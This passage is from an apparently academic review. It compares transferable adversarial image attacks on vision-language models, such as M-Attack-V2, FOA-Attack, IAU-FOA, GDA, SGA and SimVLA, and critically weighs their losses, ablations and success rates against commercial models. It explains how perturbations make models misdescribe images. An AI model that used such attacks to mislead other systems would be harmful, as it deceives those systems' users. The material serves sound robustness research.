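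Comparing two upper limits does not show which goal moves more. Cropping can change nearly every pixel while barely moving the embedding, so $L\alpha$ may be far above the embedding's actual shift. Zhao and colleagues also estimate $d$, the distance from the target to the auxiliary images, as $2(1-\cos)$ for embeddings of length 1, but this is the squared distance. With a similarity of 0.8, their estimate would be 0.4, while the actual distance is √0.4, or about 0.63. The auxiliary images may still help, but they are farther from the target than the argument suggests.

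The method also needs a photo collection that contains images similar to the target. Otherwise, the nearest images may pull the perturbation toward something else.

### Momentum as a memory of earlier crops

M-Attack-V2 also uses momentum, in the form of a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the influence of earlier gradients decays. Each earlier gradient came from different crops, so Zhao and colleagues see their use of momentum, called Patch Momentum, as another way to average over crops, with no additional passes through the surrogates.

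If the noise in each step were independent and the shared direction stayed the same, a β of 0.8 would eventually reduce the variance to a ninth, about as much as averaging nine crops. But the image changes after every step, so the older gradients were computed on outdated versions of it, while crops from the same step all come from the current image.

M-Attack-V2 combines momentum with Adam, an optimizer that divides each value's averaged gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. A pixel whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves much further than one whose gradient keeps changing direction, whereas a step that uses only the sign moves both by the same amount. The division also prevents a few large spikes from dominating the update.

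Zhao and colleagues compared Adam with plain sign steps and with sign steps that use momentum. These are the ASRs in percent:

| Update rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign steps | 98 | 46 | 90 |
| Sign steps with momentum | 96 | 57 | 87 |
| Adam | 99 | 67 | 97 |

Momentum alone helped only on Claude 3.7, and the small losses on the other two models could easily be chance. Adam scored highest on all three, so its step scaling may matter as much as its use of gradients from earlier crops. Momentum had mixed effects in M-Attack as well.

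### Removing the components one by one

The component ablation used 100 pairs and kept M-Attack-V2's surrogates unchanged. These are the results in percent, with KMR at the loosest threshold, 0.25:

| Removed component | GPT-6 Luna, ASR | GPT-6 Luna, KMR | GPT-6 Astra, ASR | GPT-6 Astra, KMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 53 | 68 | 79 |
| Crop averaging | 44 | 46 | 57 | 64 |
| Crop averaging and auxiliary images | 32 | 42 | 49 | 61 |
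| Momentum | 46 | 47 | 70 | 73 |

The evidence is strongest for crop averaging and auxiliary images together. Removing both lowered the ASR by 26 points on GPT-6 Luna and 19 on GPT-6 Astra, more than sampling error would plausibly produce. Removing crop averaging alone lowered it by 14 and 11 points, respectively. Each of these smaller drops is at most about two standard errors, but all the keyword rates fell too, which makes a real effect more likely.

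The contribution of the auxiliary images is less clear. With crop averaging in place, removing them lowered the KMR on GPT-6 Astra by only 4 points. Without crop averaging, removing them lowered it by another 8 points on GPT-6 Astra and 12 on GPT-6 Luna. Perhaps the auxiliary images matter most when the gradient is noisy. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing them was particularly harmful on GPT-6 Luna when half of the keywords had to match. This would be expected if a better choice of goals helps the victim report more of the target's content, but a single victim and 100 pairs can't establish it.

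Momentum is the least convincing component. Removing it lowered the ASR by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna but raised it by 2 on GPT-6 Astra. The two stricter keyword rates on GPT-6 Astra also rose, by 1 and 2 points, while the loosest fell. Momentum may have little noise left to remove once the attack averages over ten crops. That wouldn't explain the drop on GPT-6 Luna, but results on that model varied so much between runs that a 12-point drop is weak evidence that momentum helps.

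Even without crop averaging and auxiliary images, the attack scored 8 or 9 points higher than M-Attack, which scored 24 percent on GPT-6 Luna and 40 percent on GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison. The difference may come from the new surrogates, Adam or chance. The ablation did not test the new surrogates or Adam separately, and its results come from a different run than M-Attack's.

### M-Attack-V2 in larger and different tests

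With 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53 percent of images against GPT-6 Astra and 52 percent against GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 28 and 26 percent for M-Attack. The lead is too large to be due to chance at this sample size. An outside test in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* also favours M-Attack-V2, whose average over six commercial models was about as high as M-Attack's best result on any one of them. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, M-Attack-V2 reached 70.5 percent.

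Zhao and colleagues also replaced the source photographs with chest X-rays and aerial photographs. Against Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 scored 83 percent with the X-rays and M-Attack scored 31 percent. With the aerial photographs, the rates were 73 and 48 percent. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that consistent gradients are especially useful when the source contains few familiar objects.

But the improvement was mostly on Claude 3.7. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both attacks scored at least 91 percent with either kind of image, which left little room for improvement. M-Attack-V2 also includes the two patch-32 CLIP encoders that worked best against Claude 3.7, so much of the gain on X-rays may come from the surrogates rather than from averaging over crops. Running M-Attack with the new surrogates on the same X-rays would show how much of the gain comes from each.

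## Losses on outputs, embeddings and intermediate features

An attacker also has to choose a loss, which measures how far the altered image is from the attacker's goal. M-Attack computes it from image embeddings. Other attacks use the text a model writes, the similarity between an image and a sentence, or features inside the encoder, such as patch tokens. With each choice, the attacker assumes something different about what the surrogate and the victim have in common.

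### What surrogate and victim must share

A loss on generated text needs a complete VLM as the surrogate. The attacker changes the image to raise the probability that this VLM generates a chosen sentence. The image can transfer only if the victim's vision encoder, connector and language model together respond to it much as the surrogate's do. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their jailbreaks on generated text and found almost no transfer. These attacks are also slow because every optimization step runs the whole language model.

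A loss on image-text similarity needs only a model like CLIP, but it assumes that the victim model matches images to text the way the surrogate does. A loss on image embeddings makes a weaker assumption, that the same pairs of images have similar embeddings in both models. A loss on patch tokens also assumes that the same regions match across two images in both models.

Each of these losses compares vectors from a single surrogate, and rotating all of that model's vectors would leave every cosine similarity unchanged. The losses therefore don't require two encoders to represent a dog with the same vector. This may be why losses on embeddings and patch tokens avoid the problem that Gupta and colleagues describe for private representations.

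*Grounding-Driven Attack* divides transfer into two steps. The perturbation must first change the victim encoder's output, and that change must then alter the generated text. A loss on the surrogate's encoder addresses only the first step directly.

### Matching a caption or a picture

AttackVLM, the 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues, starts from a target sentence $c_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and has two versions. The first matches the picture to the sentence, using CLIP's image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$:

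$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(c_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)$$

The second uses an image generator $h$ to turn the sentence into a target image, and matches the two pictures:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(h(c_{\mathrm{tar}}))\big)$$

The first version looks much better on the surrogates. It scored higher on all five, and on one CLIP model its images had an average similarity of 0.576 to the target sentence, compared with 0.239 for the second version.

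On unseen models, the order reverses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, reran both versions with 1,000 images and a pixel budget of 8. (This is a different team from the ones behind the classifier review and PRAF-Attack.) The table gives the share of answers, in percent, that GPT-4 judged to match the target:

| Victim | Vision encoder | Matching the sentence | Matching the generated picture |
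|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP, patch 32 | 48.2 | 72.1 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 70.6 | 82.8 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 73.7 | 84.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 72.0 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA | CLIP, patch 14 | 27.6 | 61.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP, patch 14 | 4.1 | 15.6 |

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that image-text models may treat a sentence as a bag of words, registering which words occur but not how they relate. Such a model could hardly tell an astronaut riding a horse from a horse riding an astronaut, so its similarity score would be an unreliable goal. This may be part of the reason, but it would lead victim models to mention the right things in the wrong relation. It doesn't explain why they so often fail to report the target at all.

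Another possible reason is that the first version overfit to the surrogate. Its surrogate score of 0.576 is more than twice that of the generated pictures themselves, while the second version scored 0.239, just below them. The second version targets the embedding of an actual picture, so it has less to gain from the surrogate's quirks.

AttackVLM can also use the generated text, but only if the attacker can query the victim. It adds small random changes to the image, compares the victim's answers with the target sentence, and estimates a gradient from the differences. The surrogate and victim then don't need to behave similarly, but this is no longer strictly a transfer attack.

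### Matching groups of patches

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* that a loss on the embedding alone aligns local details poorly and leads to overfitting. Their method, FOA-Attack, keeps this loss and adds a second one on patch tokens.

FOA-Attack sorts each picture's tokens into a few clusters of similar vectors and averages each cluster. It then decides which source cluster should move toward which target cluster. Comparing the tokens one by one would be wasteful, because dozens of them may represent the same stretch of sky, and it would tie the target's content to fixed positions.

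For this it uses optimal transport, a theory about the cheapest way to move goods between two sets of places. Each of the $K$ source clusters holds a weight of $1/K$, and each target cluster must receive $1/K$. If $P_{ij}$ is the weight that source cluster $i$ sends to target cluster $j$, and the cost $c_{ij}$ is one minus their cosine similarity, the problem is

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}$$

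Suppose the source is a beach with one cluster for sand and one for sky, and the target is a dog on a lawn with one cluster for the dog and one for grass. The costs might be:

| | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sky | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Both source clusters are closer to grass than to dog, so if each moved toward its nearest match, nothing would push the picture toward a dog. Transport prevents this because the dog cluster must receive half the weight. Sending sand to dog and sky to grass gives a total weighted distance of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, while the opposite assignment gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.70. The first total is smaller, so sand moves toward dog even though it is closer to grass.

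The attack then changes the pixels to make matched clusters more similar, with each pair counting in proportion to the weight between them. FOA-Attack computes these weights with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation that also gives some weight to second-best matches. Every cluster has the same total weight regardless of its size, so a cluster covering a small dog counts as much as one covering a large lawn.

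FOA-Attack's advantage over M-Attack is modest. The IAU-FOA team tested both with the same five surrogates on 1,000 pairs, and the average ASR on six commercial models was 39.7 percent for FOA-Attack and 34.8 percent for M-Attack. In the M-Attack-V2 paper, Zhao and colleagues found FOA-Attack ahead by 4, 5 and 2 points on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That test used only 100 pairs, so each lead could be due to chance, but the leads agree well with the larger test. FOA-Attack also changes the weights of its surrogates during optimization, so local matching may not account for the whole gain.

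FOA-Attack also tries again with more clusters if the first attempt fails. If the attacker judges failure by the victim's answer, this second attempt violates the strict transfer setting. FOA-Attack's successor, IAU-FOA, keeps the number of clusters fixed.

### Clusters without a good match

In the example, the sky must send out half of the total weight, although it resembles neither the dog nor the grass. The IAU-FOA paper argues that such forced matches push the image toward accidental similarities that affect only the surrogate. The method therefore uses unbalanced transport, which lets a cluster send or receive less than its share but adds a penalty when it does.

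The penalty depends on how well a source cluster matches anything in the target. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of source cluster $i$ and target cluster $j$. The confidence of cluster $i$ is

$$r_i = \max\Big(0,\ \max_j S_{ij}\Big)$$

and IAU-FOA multiplies the standard penalty by $r_i$ divided by the average confidence. In the example, sand has a confidence of 0.6 and sky 0.2, with an average of 0.4. Sand's penalty is therefore 1.5 times the standard one and sky's only half of it, so the sky can more easily go unmatched. Target clusters all keep the standard penalty, which still discourages the attack from ignoring the dog.

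In this example, IAU-FOA's equations and penalty strength give the sky about 8 percent of the total weight instead of 50. The attack divides all weights by their sum before computing the loss, so the sand gets the other 92 percent.

The ablation in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* covers six commercial victim models with 100 pairs each. The full attack had an average attack success rate of 85.5 percent. Switching to balanced transport lowered it to 81.2 percent, and removing local matching lowered it to 69.2 percent. The average similarity between the victim models' descriptions and the target, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, fell from 65.9 to 63.5 with balanced transport and to 54.3 without local matching.

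The 16-point drop without local matching is too large to be chance, and the rate fell by at least 12 points on every victim model. The drop is also much larger than FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack. Local matching may work better when combined with VIA (IAU-FOA's changes of brightness and colour) or with IAU-FOA's larger number of clusters.

The evidence for letting clusters go unmatched is weaker. The 4.3-point difference is 26 answers out of 600, which would be about two standard errors if the answers were independent, but they are not. The rate fell on all six victims, but the team chose the penalty's strength by its results on 100 pairs per victim, which may have favoured the adaptive version.

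A further comparison on three of the victims casts doubt on the explanation. Balanced transport averaged 82.3 percent and the adaptive version 86.0 percent. Plain unbalanced transport, which uses the same penalty for every cluster, averaged 82.0 percent, although in the example it already cuts the sky's share from 50 to about 19 percent. If forced matches were a serious problem, removing most of them should have helped at least a little. Perhaps the last part of the reduction matters most, or real clusters differ less in confidence than sand and sky do in the example. The adaptive version's lead over balanced transport is 11 answers out of 300, so it could also be due to chance.

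The IAU-FOA paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a step guided by balanced transport brings the victim closer to the target than a step that pulls every source cluster equally toward every target cluster. The conditions include that the surrogate's costs identify the right pairs, and that making the right pairs more alike helps on the victim while making wrong pairs more alike doesn't. These conditions assume much of what a transfer attack has to achieve, and the proof doesn't cover unbalanced transport.

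The ablation shows that a loss on patch tokens helps, but not that the loss has to use transport. It doesn't test an attack that matches each cluster to its nearest counterpart, or one that compares the average patch tokens of the two pictures.

### Combining differently trained encoders

MPCAttack (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines features from CLIP, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B in a joint objective, with the aim of avoiding the biases of any one kind of training. The assumption is that features useful to models trained in such different ways are likely to be useful to the victim model too.

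In the IAU-FOA experiments, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 used the same five surrogates, and nearly all of MPCAttack's advantage was on Gemini models. MPCAttack scored 67.3 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 52.5 percent for M-Attack-V2, but the two attacks were within one point of each other on the two GPT and two Claude models. Results were similar on newer victim models. MPCAttack scored 71.3 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash and M-Attack-V2 scored 55.3 percent, while the attacks differed by less than two points on three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.

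With 1,000 pairs per victim, the gap on Gemini is clearly real. Both attacks had access to the same encoders, so the gap must come from how each attack uses them. Perhaps the features that MPCAttack combines are closer to those of Gemini's encoder, but this can't be checked directly because that encoder is private.

The near-tie on GPT models conflicts with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by more than 20 points on the GPT-6 models with matched surrogates. The two teams used different CLIP encoders, victim models and judges. The IAU-FOA team's comparison is probably more neutral, because they had no stake in which of the two methods did better.

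### Changing a single object

*V-Attack* describes a targeted attack with a narrower goal. The attacker names an object in the picture and a replacement, such as "dog" and "cat", and the victim model should report the replacement while describing the rest of the scene correctly. A loss on the embedding suits this goal poorly because it changes the meaning of the whole picture.

V-Attack uses the value vectors inside the encoder's attention layers. In such a layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how strongly the tokens influence each other, and the values are the content they pass on. The attack looks for patches whose values resemble the source word $t_s$ and then changes the pixels to increase

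$$\sum_{i \in I}\big[s_i(t_t) - s_i(t_s)\big]$$

where $I$ is the set of these patches, $t_t$ is the target word and $s_i(t)$ is the similarity between patch $i$'s value and the word $t$.

V-Attack uses values because patch tokens contain a lot of information about the whole picture. In the CLIP model it examines, a few dimensions of the patch tokens have very large entries, and the same dimensions stand out in the token for the whole picture. The value vectors lack these large entries. Maps of their similarity to words such as "bird" also have higher peaks and clearer outlines than maps made from patch tokens. This supports the idea that values hold more local information, although such maps are illustrations and don't measure transfer.

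Using values from the last four layers instead of only the last one improved the results on all four victims. Each caption scores 1 if it names only the target object, 0 if it names only the original, and 0.5 otherwise. With a single surrogate, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on LLaVA, from 0.28 to 0.47 on InternVL, from 0.21 to 0.33 on DeepSeek-VL and from 0.45 to 0.47 on GPT-4o. The gain on LLaVA is weak evidence of transfer because LLaVA has the same encoder as the surrogate. The larger gains on InternVL and DeepSeek-VL are better evidence because their encoders differ from the surrogate's.

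These averages aren't success rates, because a score of 0.5 could mean that half the captions named the target or that every caption was too vague to name either object. The replacement comes from the same broad category as the original, such as a lion for a bear or a burger for a pizza. That is probably easier than a change across categories, such as making a beach look like a cat.

### An untargeted attack on the regions a caption describes

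The grounding-driven attack (GDA) is the only untargeted method among these. It is based on the premise that models rely on different parts of an image. The GDA team compared each model's most important fifth of the patches, dividing the number that two models shared by the number that at least one of them selected. The result was 0.112 for LLaVA and a CLIP encoder of the kind it uses. Two random selections would give 0.111, since they would share 4 percent of all patches and together cover 36 percent. The CLIP encoder's attention was therefore almost useless for predicting which patches LLaVA used.

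A map of the patches that CLIP associates with a written caption did better, at 0.223. At that score, the two selections share about 36 percent of their patches, compared with 20 percent by chance, so the map still misses most of the patches that matter to LLaVA.

GDA gets a caption from another model and computes this map. It then maximizes three losses. The first pushes the picture's embedding away from the caption, the second pushes all its visual tokens away from the original ones, and the third pushes the patches linked to each noun phrase away from their original content. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the third loss would act on the patches for "dog" and "sofa".

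GDA's ASR was 81.7 percent on GPT-5.4, 80.0 percent on GPT-4o and 66.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best earlier untargeted attack tested, VT-Attack, scored 63.7, 64.3 and 58.5 percent on the same models. All the attacks in this test used three CLIP surrogates and random input changes. These rates can't be compared with those of targeted attacks, because any sufficiently wrong description counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

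Part of the gain may come from a more generous pixel budget. GDA treats ε as an average and allows larger changes where the caption map $M$ is high. At pixel $p$, the limit is

$$\varepsilon(p) = r\,\varepsilon + (1-r)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{M(p)}{\bar{M}}$$

where $\bar{M}$ is the map's average and $r$ is the share of the budget that GDA spreads evenly. Suppose ε is 8, GDA spreads half of it evenly, and the map highlights exactly a quarter of the picture. Colour values there could change by 4 + 16 = 20 levels, and by 4 levels elsewhere. An attack with an ordinary budget of 8 could never change a value that much. The comparison with VT-Attack therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the three losses.

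### Matching several layers, and a conflicting result

SGHA-Attack, the targeted method by Wang and colleagues, applies losses at several layers of the encoder. Early layers of a vision transformer represent simple patterns and later ones represent meaning, so a loss on the final embedding alone does not directly control most of this process. At each selected layer, SGHA-Attack compares the whole-image token and the average of the patch tokens with those of images generated from the target sentence. Averaging removes the need to match patches or clusters, but discards their positions. Another loss compares the whole-image token at each layer with the text encoder's output at the same depth.

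On LLaVA, matching only the final embedding to the sentence and the generated pictures gave a success rate of 66.1 percent. Adding the visual losses at inner layers raised it to 96.2 percent. The same addition raised the rate by 12 points on BLIP-2 and 6 on UniDiffuser. Also adding the loss on the text encoder's layers changed the rates by one point or less.

However, these open victims may have been easy targets. Wang and colleagues chose layers for three sizes of encoder and tested them on victims with encoders of those sizes, which suggests that they matched the surrogate to each victim. Their rerun of AttackVLM's picture matching also suggests this, because it raised the similarity between LLaVA's answers and the target sentence from 0.36 to 0.58, whereas the original 2023 test barely changed the score. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 also share one encoder, and SGHA-Attack's rates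 on them were within a point of each other, so testing all three shows little more about transfer between encoders than testing one.

Results for SGHA-Attack on commercial models conflict sharply. With a budget of 16 and 100 pairs, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 79 percent on GPT-4o, 67 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 26 percent on Claude 3.5. When Zhao and colleagues tested the attack for the M-Attack-V2 paper, it succeeded 1 to 4 percent of the time on commercial models, including 2 percent on GPT-6 Astra and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It matched keywords about as often as AttackVLM, which hardly worked.

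Part of the gap may arise because Zhao and colleagues used a substitute for SGHA-Attack's unpublished images. They also tested newer victim models, with a different judge and different image pairs. The newer models can't be the main reason for the gap, because M-Attack did far better on them in the same comparison.

More likely, the two teams tested different attacks under one name. For the commercial models, Wang and colleagues added their losses to M-Attack, which uses random crops and three CLIP surrogates. Their published algorithm for SGHA-Attack has no cropping. If Zhao and colleagues ran that version, a rate of a few percent is unsurprising, since AttackVLM's picture matching, which doesn't crop either, scored 0 percent on all three commercial models in Wang and colleagues' test.

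The losses still seem to help when cropping is already used. M-Attack alone scored 47, 45 and 7 percent in that test, and adding SGHA-Attack's losses raised those rates by 32, 22 and 19 points, more than chance would explain. But without varied inputs, an attack can probably overfit a surrogate's inner layers as easily as its final embedding. On the open victims, where SGHA-Attack ran with a budget of 8, JPEG compression cut its success rate from 96 to 38 percent on LLaVA and from 95 to 27 percent on BLIP-2. IAU-FOA, which combines local matching with varied inputs and a budget of 16, fell only from 85.5 to 80.3 percent on commercial models at the same compression quality.

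## Using sets of captions and images to guide the attack

A caption describes only part of a picture, so an attack guided by one caption may exploit how the surrogate processes that sentence. One remedy is to use several captions and several versions of the picture at once. Researchers developed this approach on image-text models older and simpler than today's VLMs, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from those models.

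### Retrieval tests

The attacks are usually tested on ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. In these tests, the models score how well a picture and a sentence match rather than writing descriptions. CLIP only compares the picture's embedding with the sentence's. ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture but differ in their training objectives, use the embeddings to pick the most promising candidates, then rank those with another network that processes the picture and sentence together. The two CLIP versions are CLIP-ViT, whose image encoder is a vision transformer, and CLIP-CNN, whose image encoder is a convolutional network.

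In text retrieval, the model receives a photograph and must find one of its captions in a large collection. In image retrieval, it receives a caption and must find the photograph. The standard Flickr30K test has 1,000 photographs with five captions each. An attack succeeds if the model ranked a correct match first before the attack but not after. The retrieval rates below are for text retrieval on Flickr30K unless stated otherwise.

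These attacks are untargeted, so any mismatch counts as a success. They usually alter the caption as well as the picture, typically by replacing one word. BERT-Attack finds the word whose removal changes the caption's embedding most, gets substitutes from the language model BERT, and keeps the one that best serves the attack. Their success rates therefore can't be compared with those of M-Attack, which is targeted and changes only the picture.

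The pixel budget is also much smaller, often only 2, so the altered word does much of the work. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, measured this with ALBEF as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent:

| What the attack alters | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.1 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Caption only | 12.6 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| Both, separately | 17.6 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
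| Both, with Co-Attack | 15.2 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| Both, with Set-level Guidance Attack | 45.4 | 33.4 | 34.9 |

On CLIP-ViT, altering the picture as well as the caption added only two points. On CLIP-CNN, it added almost nothing.

The later methods build on Co-Attack, published in 2022, which coordinates changes to the picture and the caption so that they reinforce each other. It succeeded 77 percent of the time on ALBEF, the model it was optimized on, but transferred slightly worse to other models than separate changes did. The altered captions probably explain the gap on the CLIP models. Co-Attack optimizes the output of ALBEF's joint network, and captions chosen this way misled CLIP-ViT only 21 percent of the time by themselves, compared with 29 percent for captions chosen using the text embedding.

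### Several captions and several image sizes

Lu and colleagues think Co-Attack transfers poorly because it uses only one caption per picture. Suppose a photograph shows a girl in a red coat feeding ducks. Caption A is "a girl feeds ducks", B is "a child in a red coat" and C is "birds beside a pond". To keep the numbers small, suppose also that the picture has only two colour values. These are the effects on the surrogate's similarity scores:

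| Caption | Raising the first value by 1 | Raising the second value by 1 | Step guided by A alone | Step guided by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| C | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

An attack guided by A alone lowers the first value and raises the second, which moves the picture away from A but closer to B and C. The three gradients sum to (3, 3), so an attack guided by all three captions lowers both values and reduces the picture's similarity to every caption. Similarity to A falls only half as much as it does when A alone guides the attack, but the other captions matter too, because in text retrieval the attack fails if any of the picture's own captions still ranks first.

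Of the Co-Attack images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, 50 percent matched a caption other than the attacked one on TCL. Lu and colleagues' method, the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), reduced this to 29 percent. The reduction was smaller on the CLIP models, from 41 to 35 percent and from 43 to 39 percent.

But using a single caption can't fully explain why Co-Attack's images transfer poorly, because the attack often failed to transfer even for the caption it was optimized against. Among the images that no longer matched that caption on ALBEF, about 60 percent still matched it on TCL.

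SGA has three stages. It first changes a word in each of the picture's captions to make the caption less similar to the original picture. It then alters the picture to reduce its similarity to all these captions at several sizes:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s \in S}\cos\big(f(R_s(x+\delta)),\, g(c_i')\big)$$

Here $c_1'$ to $c_M'$ are the altered captions, $R_s$ resizes the picture by a factor of $s$, and $f$ and $g$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders. SGA also adds a little noise to each resized copy. In the last stage, it returns to the original caption and picks a new replacement word to make the caption less similar to the altered picture.

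The gain was large for transfer between ALBEF and TCL, the two models with the same architecture. On the CLIP models, SGA was only about two points better than changing the picture and caption separately, and in image retrieval on CLIP-ViT it was one point worse.

SGA makes the image itself more effective than Co-Attack does. When only the image changed, SGA scored 21.2 percent on TCL, compared with 4.6 percent for Co-Attack. On CLIP-ViT, SGA scored 10.9 percent and Co-Attack scored 7.2 percent.

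The ablations, again from ALBEF to TCL, suggest that the additional captions are not the main reason for SGA's success. The success rate was 40.0 percent with one caption per image, 45.5 percent with two, and 45.9 percent with all five. Using several image sizes mattered more, raising the rate from 34.0 percent with one size to 44.6 percent with three. Even with one size, SGA scored more than twice as high as Co-Attack, so something else in the design must have helped. The reason may be that SGA compares the two embeddings directly instead of going through ALBEF's joint network, but Lu and colleagues did not test this separately.

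They also gave altered pictures to the small VLM BLIP and scored its descriptions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The score was 133.3 for clean pictures, 125.5 for Co-Attack's and 116.0 for SGA's. This test is closer to the attacks on current VLMs because BLIP isn't given a caption. However, SGA's 13 percent reduction in CIDEr is a much weaker effect than making the model produce a false description chosen by the attacker.

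### Sampling along the optimization path

Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, argue that SGA still overfits. All its resized copies come from the current adversarial picture, which the surrogate's gradients have already shaped. Their attack, known as DRA, computes gradients on mixtures of three pictures:

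$$e = a\,x + b\,x_{t-1} + c\,x_t, \qquad a+b+c = 1$$

where $x$ is the clean picture, $x_{t-1}$ is the picture one step earlier and $x_t$ is the current one. The possible mixtures form a triangle with these three pictures at its corners. If a colour value was originally 120, stood at 125 one step ago and is now 127, a mixture with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ has the value 123. The mixture therefore shows the surrogate a weaker version of the perturbation, and a step that works on it should depend less on the exact pattern built up so far.

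DRA draws several mixtures at each step and computes an update from each. It tries every update on the current picture, keeps the mixture whose update most lowers the picture's similarity to the caption, and resizes that mixture as SGA does to compute the final update. This selection somewhat undermines the purpose, because DRA uses only the surrogate to choose the best mixture. DRA also changes the last stage so that the new word has to make the caption less similar to the clean picture as well as to the last two adversarial ones.

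With ALBEF as surrogate and a pixel budget of 8, DRA raised the success rate from 87.9 to 91.6 percent on TCL, from 36.7 to 46.3 percent on CLIP-ViT and from 39.6 to 49.6 percent on CLIP-CNN. Gao and colleagues' ablation suggests that the larger gains come mainly from the text. On the CLIP models, the success rate fell more when they removed the change to the caption stage than when they removed the sampling in the triangle, though removing the sampling had the larger effect on TCL. Giving the clean picture more weight when choosing the word was enough to raise the rate on CLIP-ViT from 42 to 46 percent.

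*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) introduces SA-AET, the successor to DRA. SA-AET samples only from parts of the triangle near the clean picture and near earlier adversarial ones. It also compares pictures and captions in a space that leaves out redundant dimensions of the embeddings. The idea is that some of the similarity between two embeddings reflects the particular surrogate rather than their content, so removing those dimensions should help transfer.

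### A simpler attack

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-examined all three attacks and found a fault in each stage they share. In the first stage, BERT-Attack chooses which word to replace without using the picture, although the aim is to break the match between caption and picture. In the second, the captions contain words for things that the picture doesn't show. If a picture shows only a dog playing with a ball but the caption also mentions the dog's owner, pushing the picture away from "owner" wastes part of the perturbation. The third stage optimizes the caption against the surrogate a second time, which risks overfitting.

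Their own attack, SimVLA, chooses the word whose removal makes the caption fit the picture least. It then drops the least relevant word from each caption before altering the picture, and leaves out the third stage. It also uses an existing optimizer that looks for flat optima. These are the success rates in percent with ALBEF as surrogate:

| Attack | TCL, ε = 2 | CLIP-ViT, ε = 2 | CLIP-CNN, ε = 2 | CLIP-ViT, ε = 16 |
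|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 45.8 | 32.4 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| DRA | 48.2 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 57.1 |
| SA-AET | 54.7 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 71.3 |
| SimVLA | 63.7 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 72.2 |

DRA's results at the small budget need some caution because its two CLIP rates, and a third rate for image retrieval, match to two decimal places the rates that Gao and colleagues reported for SGA at a budget of 8. This could be a copying error.

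SimVLA's lead over SA-AET on CLIP-ViT shrinks from 15 points at a perturbation budget of 2 to one point at a budget of 16, which most attacks on VLMs use. At the larger budget, SA-AET also beats SGA by 24 points, so sampling along the optimization path may well produce better perturbations when the attack can change the image more. SimVLA, the simpler attack, is clearly better only at the smaller budget.

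SimVLA's advantage at the small budget comes mostly from the text. Using the old way of choosing which word to replace lowered its success rate on CLIP-ViT from 52.5 to 41.6 percent, and restoring the third stage instead lowered it to 45.8 percent. Keeping the irrelevant words or using a standard optimizer lowered it by only one or two points. Replacing a second word raised the rate to 69.3 percent, almost as much as raising the pixel budget from 2 to 16.

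JPEG compression barely affected any of the attacks at the small budget. SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT was 32.4 percent without compression and 32.6 percent with it. Ren and colleagues think this is because the models rely on matching meanings, which small pixel distortions don't disturb. A simpler explanation is that the altered word causes most of the mismatches, and compressing the image doesn't change the word.

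The evidence for removing the third stage is good for SGA but weaker for its successors. In SGA, the third stage lowered both the similarity between picture and caption on ALBEF and the success rate on CLIP-ViT, which fell from 35.7 to 32.4 percent. In M-Attack's tests, too, the best score on the surrogate came with the worst transfer. Ren and colleagues write that removing the stage helps all three older attacks on average, but their twelve published rates for SA-AET average slightly lower without it, at 36.9 percent instead of 37.2. SA-AET and DRA already take the clean picture into account when they choose the last word, so their third stage may overfit less.

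### The ranking on newer models

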